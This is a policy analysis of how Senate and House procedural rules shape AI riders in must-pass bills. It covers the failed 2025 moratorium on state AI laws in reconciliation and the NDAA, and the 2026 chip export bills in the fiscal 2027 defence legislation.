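Senators can normally offer amendments to the NDAA on any subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Amending Process in the Senate*, the Senate requires amendments to be germane only on spending and budget measures, after a vote to end debate, or when a statute or an agreement among senators requires it. Committees are more constrained, because Senate Rule XV bars committee amendments that contain significant matter outside the committee's jurisdiction. But the rule does not apply to the text of the NDAA, because the Armed Services Committee reports a new bill instead of amending an existing one.

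After the Senate invokes cloture under Rule XXII, senators have at most 30 more hours on the question. They can offer only germane amendments that they submitted in writing before the vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. The Senate defines germaneness narrowly. An amendment that deletes text or changes a number or date is germane, but one that adds a new subject is not. Unusually, the presiding officer can rule an amendment out of order without waiting for an objection. The ruling removes only the amendment, and senators vote on any appeal without debate.

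A sponsor of an unrelated AI clause therefore needs to get it into the text before cloture. The bill's managers can help by putting the clause in a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole bill, and seeking cloture on the substitute before the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate* (2021) notes that senators sometimes prefer cloture on an amendment because of the germaneness requirement. If 60 senators vote for cloture on the substitute, the requirement applies to other senators' amendments to it, not to the clause it already contains.

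### New matter in conference reports

Conference negotiators are supposed to settle the differences between the two chambers' bills, not write new policy. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Standing Rules of the Senate* reproduces Rule XXVIII, which forbids them to insert "matter not committed to them by either House" or to remove anything that both chambers agreed to. A rider that has passed both the House and the Senate in the same form is therefore better protected from removal in conference than a rider that has passed only one chamber.

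Senate precedents make the ban on new matter fairly loose, especially when the negotiators started with two complete versions of a bill. New text is allowed if it is reasonably related to something in either version. Any senator can object, and the presiding officer decides. Keeping a clause that breaks the rule takes 60 votes, either to waive the rule or to overturn the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Restricting the Content of Conference Reports* (2017).

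If the objection succeeds, it removes only the clause. But neither chamber can edit a conference report, so the Senate must turn the remaining text into an amendment and send it back to the House. The House can accept it, change it or do nothing. In the last week of December, that extra vote may threaten the bill more than the loss of one clause. The House has a similar limit on new matter, which it often waives.

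If neither chamber had passed anything like a general ban on state AI laws, the ban would probably count as new matter, because it would be hard to relate to a clause on how the Pentagon buys AI. The question has rarely come up for recent NDAAs because Congress has passed most of them by exchanging amendments, a process that Rule XXVIII's limit on new matter does not cover.

### The Byrd rule

The strictest rule applies only to reconciliation bills. Senators cannot filibuster these bills, and in the early 1980s committees began using them to pass measures that had little to do with the budget. In October 1985 Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia counted 122 extraneous items in one bill and proposed a rule against them. The Senate agreed 96 to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022). In 1990 Congress wrote the rule permanently into law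 as section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out six tests. A provision is extraneous if it fails any one of them:

- **No budget effect.** It changes neither federal spending nor revenue, nor the terms on which the government spends or collects money.
- **Missed target.** It raises spending or cuts revenue when the committee responsible has not met the target in the budget plan.
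- **Wrong committee.** It falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it.
- **Merely incidental.** It affects the budget, but that effect is incidental to its policy effect.
- **Later deficits.** It adds to the deficit after the years that the bill covers, and the same part of the bill does not offset the cost.
- **Social Security.** It changes the federal pension and disability programme.

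The income tax cuts that Congress extended in 2025 had an expiry date because of the test on later deficits. Republicans had passed them in 2017 without offsetting their long-term cost.

An AI clause is more likely to fail for having no budget effect. It must change spending or revenue, though the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, does not have to give an exact figure. A condition on spending can qualify if it is needed to decide who gets the money or how much. Eligibility rules and benefit formulas usually qualify, but a condition that could be deleted without changing the estimate probably would not.

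A clause with an added cost can still be removed if its budget effect is merely incidental. The parliamentarian judges this by comparing the size of the budget effect with the size of the policy change, without a formula. In 2015 House Republicans tried to repeal the requirement that most Americans have health insurance. Repealing it and a similar requirement for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The parliamentarian advised that the savings were merely incidental because they were "dwarfed by the scope and impact of this mandate" on some 270 million people.

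Senators then kept the requirement but cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero. The parliamentarian accepted this version because reconciliation can adjust a tax penalty, including to zero. The practical difference was small, because a requirement without a penalty is easy to ignore. Drafters learned that they had a better chance if they changed an amount of money rather than the rule behind it.

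A provision can fail the merely incidental test even if it involves large sums. In 2021 Democrats tried to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour in a reconciliation bill. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a nearly identical measure would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years and directly affect 17 million workers, but the provision failed the test. A ban on state AI laws with a small effect on the budget would appear to have a weaker case.

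### The private review and the 60-vote waiver

Senate staff do most of this work before the bill reaches the floor. They bring the text to the parliamentarian, learn which clauses are vulnerable, and then rewrite or remove them, a process known as the "Byrd bath". The process has no official steps, and if senators drop a clause after hearing the advice, the Senate records no precedent. Outsiders often have to rely on leaks or whatever senators choose to release.

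The parliamentarian also checks the House's bill before it goes to the Senate. If the bill is not mostly budgetary, or if certain provisions break the rules badly enough, the whole bill can lose its protection from the filibuster. In 2025 the House passed its reconciliation bill, held it for this review, and then voted to remove the provisions that put that protection at risk before sending the bill to the Senate.

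On the floor, any senator can raise a point of order against a provision, or even a single word. A senator who wants to keep the text has to move to waive the rule before the presiding officer decides. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and so does overturning the ruling afterwards. If the point of order succeeds, the text comes out, senators cannot offer it again as an amendment, and the rest of the bill continues. Between 1985 and September 2022, senators raised 83 points of order that reached a decision, and 73 succeeded at least in part. The Senate rejected 60 of the 69 attempts to waive the rule. These figures understate the rule's effect because they leave out provisions that senators removed in private.

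The threshold for appeals could also help a majority that wanted to ignore the rule. If the presiding officer disregarded the parliamentarian and allowed a clause, its opponents would need 60 votes to reverse the decision. The presiding officer also takes budget figures from the chair of the Senate Budget Committee, which gives the majority another advantage. In June 2025 Republicans used this to treat the extension of the expiring tax cuts as if it cost nothing, which avoided the test on later deficits. It would be harder to turn a ban on state laws into a budget measure by changing an estimate.

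### Three AI clauses in three vehicles

The table covers three possible clauses, each in three vehicles. The first clause is a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The second is a limitation rider barring the Justice Department from spending any of the bill's money on suing states over their AI laws. The third would require frontier developers to submit new models to the government for testing. Most of the entries are predictions based on rulings on other subjects.

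| Clause | NDAA | Appropriations bill | Reconciliation bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | **Rule:** germaneness, for a House floor amendment or a Senate amendment after cloture. **Way round:** put it in the committee's text, a Senate substitute or the final exchange of amendments | **Rule:** House Rule XXI and Senate Rule XVI, because it changes the law. **Way round:** a special rule in the House, then the germaneness defence in the Senate | **Rule:** Byrd rule, for having no budget effect or a merely incidental one. **Way round:** make it a condition of new federal money |
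| No money for suing states over AI laws | **Rule:** germaneness, once the clause covers money from other laws. **Way round:** as for the ban. A clause covering only the NDAA's money would do almost nothing | **Rule:** usually none, if the wording is right. **Way round:** not needed, though House leaders can block it as a floor amendment | **Rule:** Byrd rule, for having no budget effect. **Way round:** attach it to new money for the department, which may still fail |
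| Duty to submit frontier models for testing | **Rule:** germaneness, less clearly if it covers only Pentagon suppliers. **Way round:** as for the ban, or narrow it to those suppliers | **Rule:** House Rule XXI and Senate Rule XVI, because it creates a new duty. **Way round:** as for the ban, or stop agencies buying untested models | **Rule:** Byrd rule, probably as merely incidental even with a fine attached. **Way round:** offer a tax credit to developers that submit models |

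The limitation rider fits best in the appropriations bill, which provides most of the Justice Department's money. Most of the funds the NDAA authorises go to the Pentagon, which does not sue states over AI laws. The rider would probably fail in a reconciliation bill because the department would spend the money on other cases, leaving total spending unchanged.

The rider's wording would still matter. "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to bring a civil action against a State concerning its regulation of artificial intelligence" is probably a proper limitation. If the sponsor added "unless the Attorney General determines that the State law endangers national security", the Attorney General would have to make a finding that existing law may not require, and a member could object. Extending the restriction to later years would also make it legislation. In the 1930s the House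 ruled out an amendment on teachers' pay at Indian schools partly because it began with the word "hereafter".

The testing duty is harder to turn into a limitation, because a private developer doesn't need federal money to release a model. Congress could forbid agencies to buy models from developers that had not submitted them for testing, and older precedents give this some support. In a defence spending bill for fiscal 1960, the House allowed a ban on contracts with companies that paid recently retired generals, because finding out which companies did so was only an incidental duty. But in a bill for fiscal 1982, the chair ruled out a ban on grants to organisations without an "established and effective" safety training programme, because the agency would have needed a new procedure to judge them. The purchasing ban would be safest if it relied on a list of tested models that another law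 already required the government to keep.

Rewriting a requirement as a tax or spending provision so that it can pass through reconciliation can make it optional. In 2025, the Senate turned its moratorium on state AI laws into a condition on federal broadband money. The parliamentarian allowed it, but a state could then keep its AI laws by giving up the money. A tax credit for testing would have a similar weakness, because a developer that did not want the government to test its model could pay the tax instead.

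The ban probably needs 60 votes in all three types of bill. In the NDAA or a spending bill, senators cast those votes for the whole bill. In a reconciliation bill, a motion to waive the Byrd rule can apply to the ban alone, so senators can reject the ban without putting the rest of the bill at risk. The Byrd rule therefore takes away the advantage that a must-pass bill normally gives a rider. But when leaders have put a whole spending package into one amendment, a senator who objects to the AI clause under Senate Rule XVI may bring down the package with it, so opponents who want the spending bill to pass have a reason not to object.

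### When nobody asks for a ruling

Many riders are removed for reasons other than the rules. In July 2025, senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws that the parliamentarian had already allowed. In December, negotiators left the ban out of the NDAA without anyone raising a point of order. In both cases, the ban's supporters had found a way past the rules but did not have enough support for the ban itself.

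Many clauses that break the rules survive. A senator who objects to a colleague's provision can expect someone to search the bill for that senator's own provisions, and might be blamed for delaying troops' pay or causing a shutdown. Leaders also try to avoid rulings they might lose. If they learn that a senator is ready to object and they cannot find 60 votes for a waiver, they can delete the clause before the bill reaches the floor. The Congressional Record will then show no objection or vote, and will not indicate which rule, if any, was the reason.

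## Why did the ban on state AI laws drop out of two must-pass bills in 2025?

The ban on state AI laws failed in July 2025 and again in December, even though Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House wanted it to pass. Opponents had different ways to stop it in the reconciliation bill and the NDAA, but many of them objected both times that Congress would be suspending state laws without putting a federal law in their place.

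### The House's ten-year ban

The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first version of the ban late on Sunday 11 May 2025 and took it up two days later. Under the text quoted in Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025), "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The last term was very broad, covering any process that used machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a score or recommendation that materially influenced a human decision. It would probably have included the formulas that insurers use to set premiums.

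Before the floor vote, House Republicans limited the ban to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". They also exempted criminal penalties, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House's final text of *HR 1* let states keep laws that helped companies deploy AI, and general laws that treated AI like other systems doing comparable work. A state could probably still have enforced a general ban on hiring discrimination when an employer used AI, but not a law requiring audits of AI hiring software.

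The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said in June that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill by one vote. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress that the ban would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms", according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025).

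House Republicans had put the ban in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with AI. The department could spend this money the same way whether or not states enforced their AI laws, so the ban had no obvious effect on the budget. The legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025) said the ban would probably have broken the Byrd rule. Fortune (2025) reported that even Bernie Moreno, an Ohio senator who argued for a single national rule, was unsure the ban could get through the Senate's procedures.

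### Fitting the ban to the Byrd rule

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, published a different version on 5 June. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet connections. Under his version, states that enforced AI laws could not get broadband money.

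However, the 5 June text, reproduced in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), also forbade any "eligible entity" to enforce such laws, and every state was an eligible entity. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, pointed out that this provision would bind a state even if it took no money. On that reading, Cruz had kept the House's ban unconditional and added a spending penalty.

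The parliamentarian accepted a revised version on Saturday 21 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). This version called the ban a "temporary pause" and applied it only to states that received broadband money after the bill became law. It also set aside $25 million to negotiate bulk-buying contracts for AI infrastructure. Sources told Axios (2025) that this money had helped the clause pass the review, because the Congressional Budget Office could now find a small budget effect in parts of the section.

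It was unclear how much money a state would have to give up to keep its AI laws. Cruz said the condition covered only the new $500 million. But the text referred to "amounts made available under this section", and in the statute Cruz was amending, "this section" meant the whole BEAD programme. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, gave the example of Utah in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. Utah had been allocated $317 million but had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. On Cantwell's reading, the state could not commit the money until it certified that it was complying with the pause.

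Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, read the text more narrowly. They thought a state that refused the new money could usually keep its existing grant. But if a state took even a little of the new money and then broke the pause, perhaps by accident, the Commerce Department could withdraw all its broadband funding, including the existing grant.

Senators told Axios that the parliamentarian had reopened the review that week and asked for a rewrite (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). She accepted the clause again on 27 June, provided that the conditions applied only to the new $500 million (*Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, Axios, 2025). Cruz declared the issue settled.

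This greatly reduced the pressure on states. After the $25 million set-aside, an equal split among the fifty states would have given each $9.5 million. For Utah, that is about 3 per cent of the $317 million Cantwell had warned it could lose. A large state with several AI laws might well have kept them and gone without the money.

Making the ban optional to satisfy the Byrd rule had therefore defeated much of its purpose. Its supporters wanted one rule for the whole country, but an optional condition would have suspended AI laws only in states that accepted it, and the states most committed to regulating AI would have been the most likely to refuse. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, nevertheless wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". The Center for American Progress observed in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025)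 that the most likely way to achieve that was to make every state comply before it could get its existing broadband money. Cruz denied that the bill would do this.

The clause might still have faced a Byrd rule challenge on the Senate floor. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock argued that the text would probably let AI companies sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws, as courts had allowed airlines to do under similar wording in the 1978 Airline Deregulation Act. A state's promise to pause its laws can be a condition of a grant, but a company's right to sue is harder to describe that way because the company is not a party to the grant. The parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on this point, and the Senate removed the clause before anyone needed to raise it.

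### The five-year deal

Cruz still needed votes. All the Democrats opposed the clause, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of its most prominent Republican critics. Her state is home to much of the country music industry, and its ELVIS Act of 2024 protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn feared that the ban would suspend that law along with state laws on children's safety online.

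On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and named several kinds of law that states could keep, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the official text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, protected these laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

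Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in another commentary that these words probably defeated the exemption. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden on AI disproportionate. They also thought the comma before the phrase made it more likely to apply to every law on the list, not just the last item, judge-made common law. A coalition of more than 130 organisations complained that states would have to prove their laws passed the test, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The text did not assign the burden of proof, but it would have given companies grounds to sue.

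Supporters had a reasonable answer to some of this. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* pointed out that the clause had always exempted generally applicable laws, and that the compromise only named a few examples. That exemption would help protect an ordinary law on deceptive advertising, but it would do less for a law written specifically about AI voice cloning, the kind Blackburn most wanted to save.

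| Version | Key wording | States that would have had to stop enforcing AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, 11 May | "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" AI laws for ten years | All |
| House, 22 May | The same ban, on laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI | All, except for criminal penalties |
| Senate committee, 5 June | "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof may enforce" such laws for ten years | Probably all |
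| Revised Senate text, published 25 June | A ten-year pause for entities "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" | Disputed: those taking new money, or all those with broadband grants |
| Senate text, 27 June | The same pause, as a condition of the new $500 million only | Those taking some of the new money |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, 29 June | A five-year pause for those receiving "funds made available under subsection (b)(5)(A)", the new money | The same, with exemptions for laws that passed the burden test |

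### The vote of 1 July

On Monday 30 June, Senate Republicans "appeared closer" to keeping the clause, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025). That evening Blackburn withdrew from the deal. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", MeriTalk reported, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole section. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4.30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the clause.

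Cruz had withdrawn the five-year compromise by then, so the Senate voted on the ten-year version. He told colleagues that Donald Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" and that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

The clause might have survived with Blackburn's support, but probably not easily. A tie would have defeated the amendment to strike it, so the 47 Democrats needed four Republicans. Besides Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had worked against the original ban (Fox News). Susan Collins of Maine sponsored the amendment, as did Lisa Murkowski of Alaska (Congressional Record). If all five had voted with the Democrats, the Senate would have removed the clause by 52 to 48. Without Blackburn, it would still have done so by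 51 to 49, unless the deal had also won over at least one of the other four.

The final margin is a poor measure of how many senators disliked the ban, because once it was clear that the clause would lose, Republicans had no reason to vote for it and annoy their governors. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The Markup (2025) noted that the decisive opposition came from the few Republicans who could form a majority with the Democrats.

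The procedure let those Republicans oppose the AI clause without opposing the whole bill. After the time for debate on a reconciliation bill runs out, senators can still offer amendments and vote on them one after another, in a session called a vote-a-rama. The session on this bill lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy. Blackburn voted to remove the AI clause, then voted for the tax cuts later that day, when the bill passed 51 to 50. Being in a must-pass bill therefore gave the clause little protection.

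### Trying again in the defence bill

House Republicans soon looked for another bill to carry the ban. Brett Guthrie, who chairs Energy and Commerce, promised after the vote to keep working for preemption. In September a member introduced a separate bill, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which combined a temporary moratorium with a federal plan for AI.

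On 17 November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that party leaders were considering adding the ban to the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next day. He demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass it separately, Quinlan reported.

The push to add the ban to the NDAA started late. The House and Senate had both passed their own versions without it, and leaders hoped to finish negotiating the final text within days. The negotiators could still have added the ban, but the Democrats among the four Armed Services leaders could refuse, and so could Cantwell when the provision went to the Commerce Committee for clearance. Even if they had all agreed, the bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the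 provision "a poison pill" and said, "we will block it" (Lima-Strong (2025), in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*).

Republicans were also divided. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected publicly, and Hawley opposed the plan in the Senate. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, would not promise to include it. He called it controversial and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. He added that the White House was looking for a version that preserved states' rights.

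On 2 December Scalise conceded the NDAA was not the best place for the measure and said leaders would look elsewhere. The final bill omitted the ban, and Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws instead.

| | Reconciliation bill, May to July | Defence bill, November and December |
|---|---|---|
| Senate votes needed | 50 to defeat an amendment removing the ban | 60 to end debate on the whole bill |
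| Who could stop it | The parliamentarian, unless 60 senators waived the Byrd rule; four Republicans voting with the Democrats | Any of the four Armed Services leaders; the committees clearing the clause; party leaders; 41 senators |
| Was the text public? | Yes, in at least six versions | No |
| What opponents were offered | A share of $500 million, a shorter pause and exemptions for some state laws | Nothing in public; private talks about preserving states' rights |
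| How it ended | A recorded vote | Leaders dropped it |

Keeping the text private did not help the supporters much. A secret draft can protect a rider if its critics learn of it too late to organise, but Scalise announced the plan before there was an agreed text, which gave opponents two weeks to campaign against it. They assumed it would resemble the version they had beaten in July, and supporters could not point to any exemptions in reply.

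The value of the NDAA also didn't give the ban's supporters much leverage. Democrats would have had to believe that Republicans would abandon the annual defence bill to save the ban, and Republican leaders showed no sign that they would. Trump had asked for the clause but did not threaten to veto the bill without it. In the bargaining model, a clean bill was very likely, which leaves room for only a small rider.

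### The case for one national rule

The main argument for preemption is that AI products cross state borders and fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Moreno told reporters that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating interstate commerce. According to Quinlan, state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025. That number exaggerates the burden because most bills never become law, but Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws that would remain in force after the Senate's vote.

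Several statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* concern small companies. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that complying with many states' rules on "a paper-thin budget" had become a barrier to entering the market. This is a fair point, since a company with ten employees can't afford lawyers in every state as Google can. Large companies wanted relief too. Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all argued that state AI rules would hamper the technology.

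Supporters could make a stronger argument about general-purpose models, because a developer usually offers the same model everywhere. If California requires a change to the model itself, users in Texas will probably get the changed model too, although they had no vote in California. If two states make incompatible demands, the developer may have to withdraw the product from one state. Congress represents all the states and can settle such conflicts.

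But this is an argument for a federal rule, and neither attempt included one. The moratorium would have suspended state laws on hiring software or political deepfakes without creating a federal duty to replace them. Supporters answered that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, described the pause as a compromise that "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast".

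Opponents doubted that Congress would use a moratorium to pass a federal law. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress argued that conflicts between state laws often push Congress to act. Companies that had already won a moratorium would also have less reason to support a federal law. The history of privacy legislation offers some support to both sides. Many states have passed privacy laws that differ from one another, yet Congress has not passed a comprehensive federal one. But the Center blamed this partly on technology companies, which it said had opposed federal bills that would have given them uniform rules.

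### Which objection mattered most?

The Center also argued that the ban lost in July because of how Cruz had to write it for reconciliation. It was right that the 99 votes against the ban did not mean nearly every senator opposed the idea. The broadband condition also gave senators who cared little about AI a reason to object, since they might worry about their states' internet money. But reconciliation also helped the ban, because the clause needed only 50 votes to survive once the parliamentarian had approved it. Supporters failed again with the defence bill, where they could have written the ban without worrying about the Byrd rule, though the Senate's higher vote threshold for that bill makes the comparison imperfect.

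States' rights were a more consistent objection. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban in the summer, and Thune was still talking about states' rights in December. This put pressure on Republican senators that Democrats could not have applied. But it probably does not explain the July result alone. The Blackburn deal shortened the ban but otherwise restricted states' general power to regulate AI almost as much as before, and for a day it seemed likely to save the clause. Some Republicans were evidently prepared to limit the states if they got the exemptions they wanted.

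The deal broke down over child safety. According to PBS, parents whose children had died after online harms urged senators to remove the clause. Blackburn was unwilling to rely on an exemption that might not work. The issue also made the ban awkward to defend in public, because it is much harder to explain why a state should stop enforcing a law that protects children from chatbots than to argue that software companies need uniform rules.

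Many of these objections stem from the lack of a federal law. Senator Marsha Blackburn said that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy framework (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Cantwell said after the vote that senators could now work together on a national framework (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). In December, Hawley agreed that Congress should create one standard and proposed starting with a ban on chatbots for minors. All three might have accepted some preemption in exchange for the right federal law, but the broadband money and the five-year limit could not substitute for that law.

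The ban's opponents might not have accepted the same federal law. Blackburn wanted a framework that protected conservatives as well as children, while Cantwell wanted to preserve state consumer protections. Johnson was not looking for a federal standard, and told Fox News that the country would be "far better off if we passed a lot fewer laws". Adding a federal standard could have won over some opponents, but one strict enough for Cantwell might have lost Republicans who were willing to vote for the ban alone.

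## What became of the AI clauses in the defence and spending bills for fiscal 2027?

By 7 December 2026 neither bill had become law, so none of their AI clauses had either. In July the managers of the Senate's defence bill planned to add three bills on chip exports. Senators had also reportedly secured an antitrust exemption for AI companies that cooperate on security. Then Democrats blocked the defence bill over the war with Iran, and the AI clauses went into closed talks without a Senate vote.

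### Where the two bills stood

The House Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA, H.R. 8800, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* credited the committee's "strong bipartisan work", but most Democrats had turned against the bill by the time it reached the floor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House rejected the first debate rule by 198 to 224, adopted a second by 214 to 211, and passed the bill on 22 July by 216 to 212. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, had released the first drafts jointly with its Republican chair in May, but *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) quotes him as later saying that supporting anything on defence meant "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight".

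The second rule also attached the SAVE America Act, which would require stricter voter identification, to the text going to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, but Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes for it. The House bill therefore carried a rider that Democrats would find much harder to accept than a chip export clause.

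The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own bill, S. 4784, by 18 to 9 on 10 June. The Senate vote to begin debate on 14 July was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*, reported that John Thune was the only Republican to vote no, a procedural step that let him ask for the vote again later. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's, because the full Senate had not passed one.

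The same four committee leaders who had negotiated the previous NDAA were therefore in charge again. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to them in early October. By December they had largely finished, and the dispute had moved to how Congress would pass their text.

Senate leaders wanted a single bill that would fund agencies into early 2027 and could also carry the NDAA, a five-year farm bill, health care changes and a surveillance power that had expired in June (Rosenberg, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, 2026). Thune said there was no time to pass these separately. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, called the package "a mess". House Republican leaders preferred to pass a stopgap alone that week and consider the NDAA and the farm bill the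 week after, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms* (2026).

The choice could affect the AI clauses. In the Senate's package, a member who disliked a chip clause could vote against it only by also voting against keeping the government open. If the stopgap passed first, the NDAA would face no deadline until the Congress ended in early January, so a fight over one clause would do less harm, which would help whoever wanted it removed. But a package with so many disputed parts also gives leaders a reason to drop anything that might lose votes. Senators were also discussing the package's contents with the White House, which opposed the chip bills.

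The defence appropriations bill was further behind. McDougall (2026), in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, found in August that three of the four committees handling defence had marked up their proposals. The fourth was evidently the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated 15 November and labelled as preparation for a markup. Rosenberg and Rainey reported that the parties still disagreed about a full-year defence budget in early December. A stopgap lasting into 2027 would probably leave the bill to the next Congress, when Democrats will run the House and Hakeem Jeffries is expected to become Speaker.

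Most of the year's AI proposals did not suit the defence spending bill anyway. The Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports, is funded by a different appropriations bill. An antitrust exemption changes general law, which a limitation rider cannot do. The defence bill naturally suits only limits on what the Pentagon itself does with AI, and even those would have to wait if Congress passed only a stopgap.

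### The GAIN AI Act

The 2026 chip bills followed a defeat the year before. The Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2026 included the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo.

Supporters argued that demand for these chips exceeded supply, so every chip sold to China was one that an American company could not buy. Nvidia, which designs most of them, denied that its foreign sales left American customers short. The big cloud companies' interests differed from Nvidia's, because they buy chips in huge numbers and would have been first in the queue. Amazon and Microsoft welcomed changes to the bill, according to Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025). According to the same report, Nvidia's chief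 executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded important officials that having an American company serve the Chinese market was good for the United States.

The White House moved against the clause in November 2025, while negotiators were trying to finish the NDAA. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on 3 December that they had left it out. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* also treated this as a victory for the company. But Nvidia's lobbying alone may not have been enough, since the administration also opposed the clause. The final law did restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, so the negotiators were willing to accept some limits involving Chinese technology.

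Passing the Senate had not protected the GAIN AI Act. The House had not passed a matching clause, so the rule that protects text agreed by both chambers would not have applied even in a formal conference. Republican leaders in Congress could remove the clause for the president, so he did not have to threaten a veto in public.

Later that month Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. Lawfare called both chips far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the export limits. The administration had banned H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself a few months later. The GAIN AI Act would only have put American buyers first, without stopping the H200 sales.

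### Three chip bills in one amendment

On 14 July 2026 Banks announced that he had secured a successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in the Senate's NDAA. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that his office reprinted the next day, reported that the manager's amendment would also include the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Each bill deals with a different way for China to get computing power.

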